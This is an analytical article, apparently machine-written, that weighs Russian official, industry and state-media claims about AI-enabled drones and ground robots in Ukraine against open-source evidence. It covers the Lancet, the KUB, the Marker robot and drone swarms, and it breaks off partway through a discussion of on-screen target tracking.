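# Is Russian military AI overstated? Official claims and what has been fielded in Ukraine

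## What Russia claimed, what analysts doubted, and what "autonomous" means

Russia had publicized its military robots for years before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and drones have since become central to how both armies fight. Russian officials, state media and arms makers say that many of these weapons already use artificial intelligence (AI). Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, and several colleagues have argued since the first months of the war that the weapons have shown less autonomy in combat than claimed. One early claim was about the Lancet, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can search or wait over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. Its promoters called it "highly autonomous", but *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine* (Bendett and Edmonds, 2022) found little technological evidence for that.

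For about three years the sceptics' reading was the safer one, but the evidence has since changed. In April 2026 *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators say that no human picked its final target, according to Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026). A sceptical finding from 2022 may therefore have been right at the time but be a poor guide to the war now.

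### Who made which claim

People often file all the Russian statements under "Kremlin rhetoric". The label hides who was speaking, and some of the speakers were fairly careful.

In the best-known Russian statement about AI, Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that it was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". He was making a forecast about the technology, not a claim about any Russian weapon. Analysts often quote him as proof that Russia builds military AI to compete with the United States and China. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, thinks this competition is only one reason, and adds Russia's long border to patrol, its shrinking supply of soldiers and its wish to look like a great power.

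General Vasily Elistratov, who ran AI development at the Defence Ministry, went much further in August 2024, when he told a military forum in Moscow that Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners". Fox News' *Expert dismisses Russian commander's 'highly unlikely' claim about crucial military advantage* (2024) disputed this by citing Rebekah Koffler, a former US military intelligence officer, and by comparing the $54 million for AI in Russia's 2024 federal budget with $1.8 billion in two years of American defence budgets. The two sums do not measure the same thing. Russia's own national AI strategy, which the government had updated six months before the speech, is better evidence against his claim. It names the United States and China as the leading powers and, on CSIS's reading, does not present Russia as their competitor in frontier research. Russia could still arguably be ahead in some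 narrower field. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article for The Moscow Times, calls Russia a laggard in frontier models but a leader in applying machine learning to acts of war.

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has made smaller claims, which are easier to check. In autumn 2024, ThePrint reported, he said that two detachments with AI-powered drones were already operating in eastern Ukraine and in the Russian regions of Belgorod and Kursk, and his ministry planned five more. *Белоусов заявил, что ВС РФ создают витрину данных для применения ИИ* (2026), published by the armed forces' television channel Звезда, reports what he told a group of war correspondents on 29 June 2026. He said that drones mainly use AI to navigate and to recognise images and lock onto targets automatically, and that the army was still filling the database it will use to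 train its neural networks. On another occasion, according to the state news agency TASS, he told graduating officers that "behind every algorithm and machine, there is a human being".

State media made the same meeting with correspondents sound grander. Sputnik's *West Lags Behind Russia's Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026) credited Belousov with praising the army's "AI-powered unmanned units", but that phrase is Sputnik's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. RT's *Белоусов* (2026), a Russian-language item on the same remarks, had a headline about the drone troops' effectiveness that did not mention AI. Sputnik also cited two "military experts", who were not speaking for the ministry. One of them called an AI-equipped version of the Geran, Russia's long-range attack drone, a "breakthrough".

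An exaggeration by a drone maker or a former official is weak evidence that the Defence Ministry exaggerates too. Manufacturers have goods to sell. Nadibaidze quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, who wrote in 2017 that combat robots had become "a promising export product" and a way to show the world that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Dmitry Rogozin, once head of the Russian space agency, promoted the Marker ground robot in early 2023, when he no longer had any say over what the army bought.

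The newest official claim is also among the vaguest. On 24 November 2026, a deputy defence minister said that the use of AI in combat had become a reality for both Russia's forces and NATO countries, according to Sputnik Georgia's Georgian-language report *რუსეთის თავდაცვის სამინისტრო* (2026). Hardly any of the sceptics would deny that, but its significance depends on what the AI does.

### Four steps of autonomy

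Suppose a Russian crew sends a drone against a supply truck some way behind the Ukrainian front. Software could do a small or large part of the job.

With **remote piloting**, a human pilot does almost everything. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed, finds the truck and steers the drone into it. This depends on a radio link, which electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links and satellite navigation) can cut. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and hills or trees block the signal.

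**Navigation without satellites** gets the drone to the right stretch of road when jammers block GPS. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view of the ground with terrain data that the crew loaded before take-off. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes the process similarly. The pilot still has to look at the road and choose which vehicle to hit.

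**Terminal guidance** is automatic steering in the last stretch of flight, onto a target that a person has already picked. For example, a pilot sees a truck and marks it on the screen. Machine vision, which is software that finds or follows objects in a camera image, then tracks the truck and corrects the drone's course. The drone can still reach the truck if it loses its link to the pilot.

In **autonomous target selection**, the crew sends the drone to an area without marking a target. The software searches the images for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, scores what it finds and steers the drone into a good enough match. No person approves the choice, so nobody would catch the mistake if the software picked a civilian vehicle. This fits the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which Nadibaidze cites, as weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input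 once someone has switched them on.

The categories in the list are not always easy to tell apart. A drone that can recognise trucks does not necessarily choose among them. Its software can draw a box around every truck on the pilot's screen and then wait, which keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must choose or approve each target before the strike. The lack of a radio is also weak evidence of autonomy by itself, since a crew can send a drone with no radio to fixed coordinates, where it will hit whatever is there. And a drone under terminal guidance may lose its truck beneath some trees and pick up a different one on the far side. The pilot would probably say that a person had selected the second truck, but a lawyer might disagree.

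Engineers can truthfully use the word "AI" for navigation by camera, terminal guidance and autonomous target selection, because each may use a neural network. Much of the quarrel over Russian claims comes from this. The two jobs Belousov named in June 2026 are navigation without satellites and something close to terminal guidance, though his "mainly" leaves room for more. During his visit in 2024, a soldier showed him a simulated attack on a small boat and explained that the drone locks onto the target and will steer towards it "even if there is a loss of control" (ThePrint's translation), which is terminal guidance. Neither the minister nor the soldier had described a machine that searches for targets by itself, though a reader who sees only the phrase "AI-powered drones" may well picture one.

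Ukrainian researchers describe Russian drones in much the same way as Belousov. Kontur's *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 study of 106 Russian AI companies, lists navigation without GPS and the recognition of people and vehicles as the main uses of AI in drone development. The two sides have opposite interests, so this modest description is probably about right for most of the drones, though a few may do more.

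### Four ways to overstate

The word "overstated" is also ambiguous. A critic who says that Russia overstates its military AI may be making any of four charges, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The critic may mean that the software lacks the advertised function. This is the hardest charge to prove from outside, since strike video rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the target. Bendett and Edmonds reported a lack of evidence for the Lancet's advertised autonomy but did not quite say that it was absent. They expected more facts to emerge as Russia used more of the weapons.

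In other cases, the function exists but Russia has not fielded it. Here, "fielded" means that troops use it in combat, not just that it has been announced, exhibited or tested. Bendett (2022), in *To Robot or Not to Robot?*, wrote that few of the dozens of robotics projects the Defence Ministry had funded ever reached serious testing.

A third possibility is that troops have the weapon, but only in small numbers. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that follows the fighting closely, took roughly this position in June 2025 in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* summarized ISW's finding: neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Either army could have changed that in the year and a half since.

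Finally, a weapon may be at the front but work badly. Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, reported this problem in an earlier generation of drones. Both sides had boasted that versions of their drones, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout, used AI to identify and home in on targets. The experts it cited found that neither side had got the AI to work well enough for war.

One captured drone with the right computer and software inside could refute the charge that the function does not exist. If it came down on a combat mission, it would also show that Russia had fielded the function. It would not show how many other such drones there are, or how often they hit military trucks rather than civilian vans. Analysts need counts and hit rates for that, and armies seldom publish them. None of the four charges applies to Elistratov's claim of being "ahead of our foreign partners",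 because it is a comparison and he did not say what he was comparing.

### The analysts and their sources

Bendett is named more often than anyone else in this dispute. His official CSIS biography, *Samuel Bendett*, places him in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a research organisation near Washington that serves the US Navy and other government clients. He also holds posts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and at CSIS, according to International Policy Digest's *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*. Three of the four main bodies therefore share an analyst, so their agreement counts for somewhat less than three separate opinions would.

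All of them do open-source analysis, which is research from public material. CNA's strength is that its analysts read Russian. They publish a newsletter on Russian AI and autonomy every two weeks (CNA, 2022), and CNA's papers on the war cite Russian newspapers, Telegram channels, and videos and photographs that soldiers and enthusiasts post online. *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2023) uses this material to compare the systems CNA had expected with those that turned up. The method is good at establishing that a certain drone is at the front, but much weaker at establishing what the drone's software does, because a photograph of an airframe cannot show that.

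Bendett openly discounts Russian announcements, some of which he calls "hyperbolic". In a 2022 essay, he described how the press covered Russian exercises before the war. In those reports, the drones always found the enemy, often described as "saboteurs", who rarely tried to jam them or shoot them down, and the side with the drones won. An analyst who took the reports at face value would have badly misjudged the war in Ukraine. But in the same essay Bendett defended much of the pre-war analysis, and argued that after a weak start Russian forces were using drones more or less as they had trained to. He doubted the claims about autonomy and the industry's promises of large numbers very soon. In the International Policy Digest interview, from December 2025, he still held that people control most of the drones in the war, which is compatible with a minority operating without human control.

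CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024, found that humans piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones. Three months later, CNAS (2024) reported that the Russian military was adding AI to loitering munitions, other drones and certain ground robots, though sanctions were holding back its AI development to some extent. Stepanenko, Trotter and colleagues (2025) reported in ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* that Ukrainian forces had examined the debris of a Shahed, the Iranian design on which the Geran is based. They found an advanced camera, a computer able to run AI and a radio for a remote operator. A drone with this equipment could be doing any of the four steps, so the debris alone doesn't establish which ones it performed.

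CSIS's 2026 study drew on the widest range of sources: Russian policy documents, statements by senior officials, more than 150 Telegram channels (some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers) and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Foreign specialists on the Russian army checked its technical interpretations. The Telegram groups are valuable because engineers there complain about what fails. On the V2U, however, CSIS relies on Ukrainian technical analysis of captured drones, and Ukraine, as a party to the war, has its own reasons for what it publishes.

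On Meduza's podcast in November 2026, Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, urged caution with both Russian military journals and state media. Articles by Russian officers can still show what the army wants from AI and how it thinks about the risks. Her 2022 report uses them for that purpose and treats what Russia can actually do as a separate question.

The podcast also discussed whether Ukrainian assessments call for the same caution, and a recent case suggests that they do. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of neural networks in drones. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, welcomed the claim, and *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026) quoted experts who agreed with him. An admission against one's own side normally deserves some trust, but a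 Ukrainian adviser who wants more money for AI drones has a motive to say that the enemy is ahead. Nadibaidze said two months later that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI. Both may be right, since his claim was about drones and hers covered the whole field, including the software that helps commanders make decisions.

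## The inventory: forecasts, the Marker robot and what reached the front

CNA ran a rough test of Russia's claims by listing its uncrewed systems and then checking which ones appeared in the war. In February 2022, the month of the invasion, *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2022) listed 18 systems that Russia could use against Ukraine. CNA checked the list in July 2022 and again in March 2023.

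### The forecast and the two checks

Eleven of the 18 systems were drones, mostly for reconnaissance. The most numerous was the Orlan-10, a small aircraft with a range of up to 120 kilometres that finds targets for artillery. Edmonds and Bendett expected drones to matter a great deal, but they thought uncrewed ground vehicles were "unlikely to make a major appearance", because existing ones were remote-controlled and their operators had to stay fairly close. The list did not include the Marker robot.

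Four months into the war, Bendett and Edmonds found largely what they had expected. Orlan-10s were in wide use, and Ukrainians were shooting down many of them. The bigger armed drones, the Forpost-R and the Orion, appeared in only a few videos. They found no combat robots on the ground and no uncrewed vessels at sea. The Uran-6, a mine-clearing vehicle, appeared in what looked like "carefully orchestrated videos", while sappers on foot did most of the demining. They also found no trace of the drone swarms that the Defence Ministry had boasted of before the war and that state media had reported in a 2020 exercise.

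The March 2023 report ends with a table of 31 systems. Edmonds and Bendett marked 17 of them as present in Ukraine and the other 14 as not present.

| Kind | Seen in Ukraine by March 2023 | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Eleron-3, Orlan-10, Orlan-30, Korsar, Takhion, Zastava, ZALA, Granat, Lastochka, Kartograf, Forpost, Orion, Lancet, KUB | Okhotnik, Altius, Volk-18, R-2200 helicopter, two unnamed drones |
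| Ground | Scarab, Uran-6, Prohod-1 | Udar, Marker |
| Sea | none | Kadet-M, Poseidon, Galtel, Vityaz |
| Other | none | swarm technology, the Fedor humanoid robot |

The 2022 list did well as a forecast. All eleven of its drones reached the war, counting the Leer-3, a phone-jamming version of the Orlan-10 that CNA discusses in the text but not in the table. Two of its four ground vehicles did too. But most of these systems were already in service, which made their use fairly easy to predict, and the same people made and assessed the forecast.

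The table is only a loose test of Russian claims. Of the fourteen systems listed as absent from Ukraine, only the Galtel, an underwater vehicle, had been in the forecast. The others came from a wider set of systems that CNA believed Russia was developing. Some would not be expected in Ukraine. The Poseidon, for example, is a nuclear-armed torpedo, so its absence is not evidence of whether Russia exaggerated. The Okhotnik and the Altius, two large combat drones, each existed only as a single model in state trials. CNA thought they were highly unlikely to appear soon, which was a fair judgement for 2023, although an Okhotnik came down over eastern Ukraine in October 2024.

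The Marker, the swarms and the humanoid robot, whose promoters had promised some of the most advanced autonomy, are among the systems that did not reach the front. Those that did were mostly reconnaissance drones and mine-clearing vehicles. The KUB and the Lancet complicate this pattern because their makers had advertised AI and both weapons reached the front.

### Quadcopters from China and Shaheds from Iran

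The table covers only Russian designs, so it leaves out quadcopters, whose scarcity surprised CNA most. In January 2021 the Defence Ministry confirmed that it was buying them in large numbers for all its services, but there was little sign of them when the invasion began. Soldiers complained that without drones they were like "blind kittens", unable to see what lay a few kilometres ahead.

Volunteers filled much of the gap with Mavics, small camera drones that the Chinese company DJI makes for civilians. One Telegram channel with more than 1.3 million followers published a shopping list and asked for donations. DJI suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, so the volunteers looked for Mavics in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet states and East Asia. According to some of the Telegram channels that CNA followed, unskilled operators lost one in three quadcopters on the first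 or second mission.

Iran supplied the longer-range drones from about August 2022. The most important was the Shahed-136, a loitering munition that reportedly cost about $20,000. Edmonds and Bendett saw the purchase as a sign that Russia could not make such weapons in the same quantity and quality. By some accounts, Ukraine shot down up to three-quarters of the first batch. The slightly smaller Shahed-131 relied on a civilian GPS receiver and drifted off course where jammers suppressed the signal. The Mavic and these early Shaheds were important in the war for reasons other than AI.

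Why couldn't Russian industry fill the gap itself? Part of the answer came from the Defence Ministry, which admitted in September 2022 that most Russian-made drones did not meet its requirements. It blamed the country's weak "element base", meaning the quality and supply of microelectronics, sensors and other parts. CNA adds several further reasons:

- Large firms were building heavier, specialised military drones, and either lacked the resources to mass-produce small ones or had no government order to do so.
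- Developers competed with each other and shared little.
- Some of them produced working technology and then shelved it when the money or the ministry's interest ran out.
- Firms that could build a good prototype struggled to move to mass production.

The large arms maker Almaz-Antey unveiled a quadcopter called the Dobrynya in late 2022. Russian drone enthusiasts immediately recognised its frame as that of a Chinese racing drone. The company replied that the frame, flight controller and software were Russian, but conceded that the camera, transmitters and antennas were imported. It said it could hardly have ignored its competitors' experience when it was trying to catch up.

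All this describes the war's first year. Russia has since become much better at mass production, partly, CSIS found, by financing cheap designs that volunteers had already tried at the front. The early production problems still bear on the AI claims made at the time, because a firm that cannot get enough sensors or move past the prototype will have trouble fielding any drone, with or without AI.

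### The Marker

The Marker robot is the clearest case of an AI showpiece that achieved little in the war. Android Technologies, a Russian robotics firm, began work on it in March 2018 for the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body roughly comparable to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The firm built five of the three-tonne vehicles, two on tracks and three on wheels, according to the trade website Army Technology. They were test beds for computer vision, navigation and group control, and the sponsors assumed that other companies would later use the results to build weapons.

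State media nevertheless presented the Marker as proof of Russia's technological prowess. Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* describes glossy videos with a rock beat. The magazine's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* reports that the vehicle moved in formation with 15 quadcopters in a 2019 demonstration. Its turret followed the movements of a soldier's rifle scope, so the soldier was doing the aiming.

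The best evidence of real autonomy is from December 2021, when four Markers completed a set route in the Chelyabinsk region as part of their acceptance tests. Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle* quotes the developers' account of one drive over snow-covered forest-steppe. They said the vehicle received the coordinates of its destination and got there in an hour and a half, using its cameras and neural networks to steer around trees, ravines and bushes. This is a respectable navigation result, but the vehicle was not under fire, and the drive is little evidence of whether a Marker could find a tank. In January 2022 the head of Android Technologies, Yevgeny Dudorov, announced that work on the Marker was complete.

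A year later, Dmitry Rogozin gave the Marker a new role, destroying Western tanks. By then he was leading a volunteer group of military advisers called the Tsar's Wolves, and Ukraine's allies had just promised it more than 100 of these tanks. According to Hauptman (2023), in *Russia says it will fast-track testing of tank-killing robot in Ukraine*, Rogozin told a state news agency on 26 January that the armed version should be ready to destroy the American Abrams and German Leopard tanks "along with the crews" by the time the tanks arrived. The Marker was meant to recognise them. Army Technology describes an electronic catalogue of target images, in visible light and infrared, that helps the control system identify enemy equipment automatically.

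On 2 February Rogozin announced that the first four robots had reached Donbas. According to TASS, he said his team was loading target images and fitting anti-tank weapons. His Telegram post included a video of two Markers coming off trucks.

Even taken at face value, the claim was vague about the robot's autonomy. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Bendett could not tell whether Rogozin meant a remote-controlled Marker, one that drove itself but left the choice of target to an operator, or one that selected targets itself but left the final decision to the operator.

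Bendett had four main objections to the plan.

**The Marker had undergone no known combat test.** Its tests, including the forest drive, had taken place in controlled conditions. Bendett told Popular Science that he knew of "no real combat stress test", though he allowed that there might have been secret trials. Because Donbas was full of weapons and countermeasures, he expected the Russians to fall back on remote control to avoid losing the vehicles.

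He said in *Can Russia’s Combat Robots Compete with U.S. Abrams Tanks?* (Cook, 2023) that the Abrams and Leopards were "not going to be operating on their own". Infantry in armoured vehicles would support them, as would aircraft or drones overhead, so a robot that recognised a tank and fired at it would still face the rest of the force.

Russia had too few Markers to treat them as expendable. It had five and was sending four, whereas an army with hundreds of ground robots can accept losing some.

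**Someone would have to recover a broken robot.** If soldiers have to retrieve it under fire, that defeats the purpose of using a robot to keep them out of danger. Bendett said he had never seen Russian military academics discuss this problem.

These objections are good, but only the first has much to do with AI. A Marker could recognise every Leopard it saw and still be useless against them for the other three reasons. Bendett told Popular Science that the Marker had "limited autonomy capability for movement and target selection", but he doubted that this would work on a real battlefield. He found a scouting role more plausible, in which the Marker would hide behind a wall and send up a drone on a cable to 150 metres. Rogozin claimed it would see 15 to 20 kilometres from that height.

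The fate of the four vehicles is unclear. CNA's table, published six weeks after Rogozin's announcement, still lists the Marker as not present, and in the accompanying text CNA advises readers to doubt his statements until there is more evidence. In August 2023 the Russian magazine Profile reported that a Marker with a gun and grenade-launcher module had hit targets faster and more accurately than a person could, though in tests rather than combat. There are few, if any, later dated reports.

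One later article, Army Recognition's *Russian Army Deploys Marker Drones for the First Time in Ukraine*, does describe Markers in battle, attacking with grenade launchers at Berdychi, a village near Avdiivka, in spring 2024. It seems to misidentify the robots. The same website's *Combat Capabilities of Russian Courier Ground Robot in First Russo-Ukrainian Drone Clash* identifies them as Couriers, a much less celebrated model, and so does Atlas News. The Institute for the Study of War's account of the fight reported footage of Ukrainian forces striking the robots but did not name the model.

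A search of the public record therefore turns up no confirmed combat use of the Marker. Rogozin would surely have published video of a Marker destroying a Leopard, and Ukrainians would probably have published video if they had knocked out a Marker at the front, as they did at Berdychi. The lack of such footage is fairly strong evidence that the Marker never became the tank killer Rogozin had promised. It is much weaker evidence against a quiet trial behind the lines or a few weeks of scouting, and it doesn't show whether the catalogue of tank images worked.

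Simpler Russian ground robots did eventually reach the front. According to Atlas News, the first recorded Russian use of armed ground robots in combat was at Berdychi. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes videos from March and April 2026 of Courier robots towing a supply trailer, carrying an automatic mortar and firing a North Korean rocket launcher. The supply robot in the Defence Ministry's video had a human operator. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, reports that Russia adopted ground robots considerably later than Ukraine.

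Some claims about ground robots are still hard to check. When a Russian airborne brigade was said to have attacked using only robots, Bendett told Trench Art, a military news site, that no footage of the assault was public. But much of the newer publicity is modest. Sputnik's *Rostec Rolls Out Enhanced Depesha-MK Robotic System* (2026) advertises a bigger cargo compartment, stronger engines and the ability to tow heavier trailers. CNA's forecast that ground robots would play no major part was right for the first two years of the war but is now out of date.

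### The Uran-9 and the swarms

The Marker had a precedent in the Uran-9, an armed ground robot that Russia tested in Syria in 2018. Its operators could control it from no more than 300 to 500 metres away and sometimes lost control of it altogether, and it often broke down. Edmonds and Bendett's 2022 forecast also lists problems with its weapons and with the operator's view of the surroundings. Russian defence officials publicly admitted that it could not do its job. The Defence Ministry said it had made the necessary changes, and it began acquiring the robot in 2021. Hauptman mentions a state media report that the Uran-9 had gone to Ukraine, but CNA saw no sign of it there in either July 2022 or March 2023.

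The episode partly supports the sceptics, because Russia had promoted a robot that did not work. But Russian officials then said so in public, which counts against the view that they exaggerate everything.

Drone swarms have a longer record of promises. Kronshtadt, the company that makes the Orion, has promoted them since 2021. In its concept a human operator plans the mission and names the targets, and software then flies the drones and divides the work among them. The drones keep exchanging data, so that if one is lost another can take over its task, or even the leadership of the group. A large combat drone called the Grom was supposed to command up to ten small ones in this way. (Kronshtadt called the small ones Molniya, but they are not the cheap Molniya drones that volunteers later designed.)

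CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded these swarms, and its Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another drone maker to write the swarm software, which CSIS reads as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempts had failed. The company presented an updated Grom airframe at an arms show in 2024, but the drone was still in development. By August 2025 industry observers were describing Kronshtadt as heading for bankruptcy, with mounting debts, lawsuits from subcontractors and the loss of a major investor.

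The Orion, which does fly in Ukraine, has also fallen short of its publicity. Kronshtadt advertised an AI-assisted workstation for the drone's operators, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions did not find an onboard computer capable of running much AI. CSIS concluded that the Orion is essentially a conventionally piloted drone with some automated help.

CSIS also argues that if Russia had working swarms, someone would have seen them by now, because Russia is willing to use experimental and half-finished weapons in combat. That argument is reasonable in 2026, but it would have been a poor one in 2022. In December of that year Dudorov, the Marker's maker, complained that the Russian army would not use anything in the war that it had not already tested on its own ranges, so the army could have had a working system for some time before anyone saw it at the front. CSIS's finding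 also applies only to Kronshtadt's kind of swarm, and it credits a different drone, the V2U, with a cruder form of group flying.

### Sanctions and the state

In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett tried to explain the gap between Russia's statements and its capability. Sanctions had cut Russia off from some established supply chains and forced it to reorganise its high-tech research and production quickly. Many IT specialists had left Russia after the invasion. The Kremlin was responding by funding AI companies, trying to replace imports, expanding training and building closer ties with China. It was also centralising AI development and pushing civilian and military organisations to work together.

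He expected Russia to trail the United States and China in the near to medium term, but thought it might take greater risks with the AI it had if it felt it was falling behind. He also wrote that it was often difficult even to estimate whether the Defence Ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

In 2023 CNA partly blamed the drone shortage on a lack of leadership from the top. The state has since taken a stronger lead, and in February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service. The state had been slow to order the simple drones that soldiers were asking for, and more central control might fix that. But it might also worsen the problem seen at Kronshtadt, which lived on government contracts and kept promising swarms. CSIS counts that dependence and the company's close ties to state research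 institutes among its weaknesses. Sanctions have raised costs and caused delays, but Western chips still turn up in Russian drones.

### What an inventory misses

CNA could only list systems that someone had announced, exhibited, filmed or shot down. The Korsar, which CNA describes as highly secret, is in the "seen" column because Ukrainians shot one down in November 2022. If they hadn't, it might have looked like another drone that never reached the front. Bendett noted in 2024 that Russia was publishing less about its military technology than before the invasion, so such gaps have probably grown.

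A list that starts from advertisements is also biased. It catches boasts that came to nothing, such as the claim that the Marker robot would destroy tanks, but tends to miss weapons that nobody boasted about. CNA's pre-war list included no Mavic or Shahed drones, and nobody had showcased the Courier robot. If a small Russian firm quietly put a computer that picks its own targets into a cheap airframe, analysts might learn of it only when one landed in Ukraine without exploding.

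## Advertising and strike video: the KUB and the Lancet

The KUB and the Lancet are loitering munitions from Zala Aero, the drone-making arm of the Kalashnikov arms group. Both reached the front, but what their software did in combat is disputed. For much of the war, the main public evidence was the maker's publicity and the strike videos that Russian channels chose to release.

### The KUB and its press releases

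In March 2022, photographs spread online of a small drone that had crashed in a Kyiv street without its warhead exploding. Weapons experts identified it as a KUB, and on 17 March WIRED ran the headline "Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare". The subtitle cited the maker's claim that the drone could use AI to identify targets, but WIRED said it was unclear whether the drone had done so in Ukraine.

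Later that spring, CSIS published *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* by Gregory Allen, who directed a project on AI governance there. Allen found that the claim rested mainly on two press releases from 2019.

ZALA Aero's *NEW TECHNOLOGY BASED ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AIVI* (2019) announces a product called "Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification" (AIVI) and describes cameras and software that recognise more than 1,000 objects at once from on board a drone. The suggested uses include finding missing people, fires, illegal dumps and oil spills, and the text names no weapon. Allen wrote that the Russian version never mentioned military applications, but that would be slightly too strong for the English version, which lists "aerial reconnaissance" as the first use. Bendett and Edmonds cited the same announcement as a claim that Zala's civilian and military drones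 included AI.

The other release, *Kalashnikov Concern created KYB-UAV*, introduced the KUB itself at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. It came from Rostec, the state corporation that partly owns Kalashnikov, and calls the drone an "intellectual" weapon but does not mention AI. In the English text that Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its 'suicide drone' in the MENA region* reproduces, the target coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image".

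Allen thought that "payload targeting image", which many readers took to mean AI, more likely meant that an operator picks a target on the drone's video feed. A Rostec executive had compared the KUB to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which looks nearly identical and works this way. On this reading, the KUB has only terminal guidance, and Allen grouped it with fire-and-forget missiles such as the Javelin, which have processed heat images for decades without neural networks.

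He also doubted that Zala could simply move its civilian software into a weapon. A neural network has to be trained on labelled pictures that resemble the ones it will process in use. A company can get plenty of pictures from industrial and farming customers, but it has few chances to film an enemy's tanks.

Allen also argued that if the KUB could choose targets, Kalashnikov would probably have said so in its brochure. The company was promoting the KUB to buyers at home and abroad, and it had talked openly about wanting a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks. This is a good argument about the 2019 model but a weaker one about any later upgrade, which a company might keep quiet about in wartime. Allen accepted that an upgrade was possible, but nobody had offered evidence of one.

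Some outlets that repeated the WIRED story dropped its caveat, and the claim itself expanded. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, attributed to Zala the claim that an operator could upload a picture of a target before launch and the KUB would then find similar targets by itself. Neither press release contains that claim, though the article explains that the operator decides whether to attack. Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* kept the doubt and warned that it might be nearly impossible to tell whether AI or a remote pilot had guided the drones.

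The KUB is therefore a poor example of Russian exaggeration about AI, because much of the exaggeration came from the Western press. The weapon does seem to have been disappointing at first. Bendett and Edmonds counted only a limited number of strikes, and several KUBs appeared to have crashed without exploding. Kalashnikov kept developing it. According to Kalra's *IDEX 2025*, the company said a newer model, the KUB-2E, was already in service with Russian forces.

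### What Zala promised for the Lancet

Zala's claims for the Lancet went further. UAS Vision's *New loitering munition from ZALA AERO* (2019) reproduces the original press release, which describes the Lancet as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", a phrase that, read literally, means autonomous target selection.

But another English version from the same period differs by one word. Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov completes kamikaze Zala drone trials*, which draws on an interview with Zala's chief designer, says the Lancet can independently detect "the assigned target". If someone has assigned the target, the drone only has to find it again and hit it. The two sentences are similar enough to look like translations of the same Russian original, so part of the Lancet's reputation for finding its own targets may come from a translation that left out "assigned".

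Allen took the Lancet's advertisement more seriously than the KUB's. He thought Kalashnikov was clearly selling the Lancet as an autonomous weapon that a customer could also fly by remote control, as Russia had done in Syria. The promise of autonomy had a precedent in Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s. It circles over an area and attacks enemy radars by homing in on their emissions, without modern AI. Allen expected Russia to be tempted to switch on the Lancet's autonomous mode in Ukraine if the drone performed as advertised.

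Russia acknowledged in June 2022 that it was using the Lancet in Ukraine. CNA found little technical evidence to support the weapon's "highly autonomous" label. In March 2023, Ukrainian authorities displayed a downed Lancet with chips from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx, according to the Kyiv Independent. Such chips are some evidence of autonomy because they can run image-recognition software, but they have many other uses.

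Others repeated Zala's advertisement as fact. OECD's *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict* (2023), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the Lancet as a system that recognises and autonomously attacks targets. Such entries are not independent confirmation of Zala's claims.

### What a box on the screen can mean

On 18 October 2023 a Lancet attacked what appeared to be a Ukrainian RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk, about nine kilometres from the front. In the video the operator keeps the vehicle inside a large square frame. A green border then appears around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the vehicle until the strike.

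EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* described this attack, and another on a self-propelled gun a few days later, as "without human intervention". Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* more cautiously explained the display as image processing and target tracking that still relied on an operator. The video supports the more cautious reading, since the operator has the launcher in the frame before the software displays any message.

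At least three different arrangements could have produced the same picture.

A simple tracker stores the part of the image that the operator has drawn a box around. In each new frame, it compares that patch with nearby parts of the picture and moves the box to the closest match. It needs no information about what a rocket launcher looks like, so it can follow a haystack just as well.

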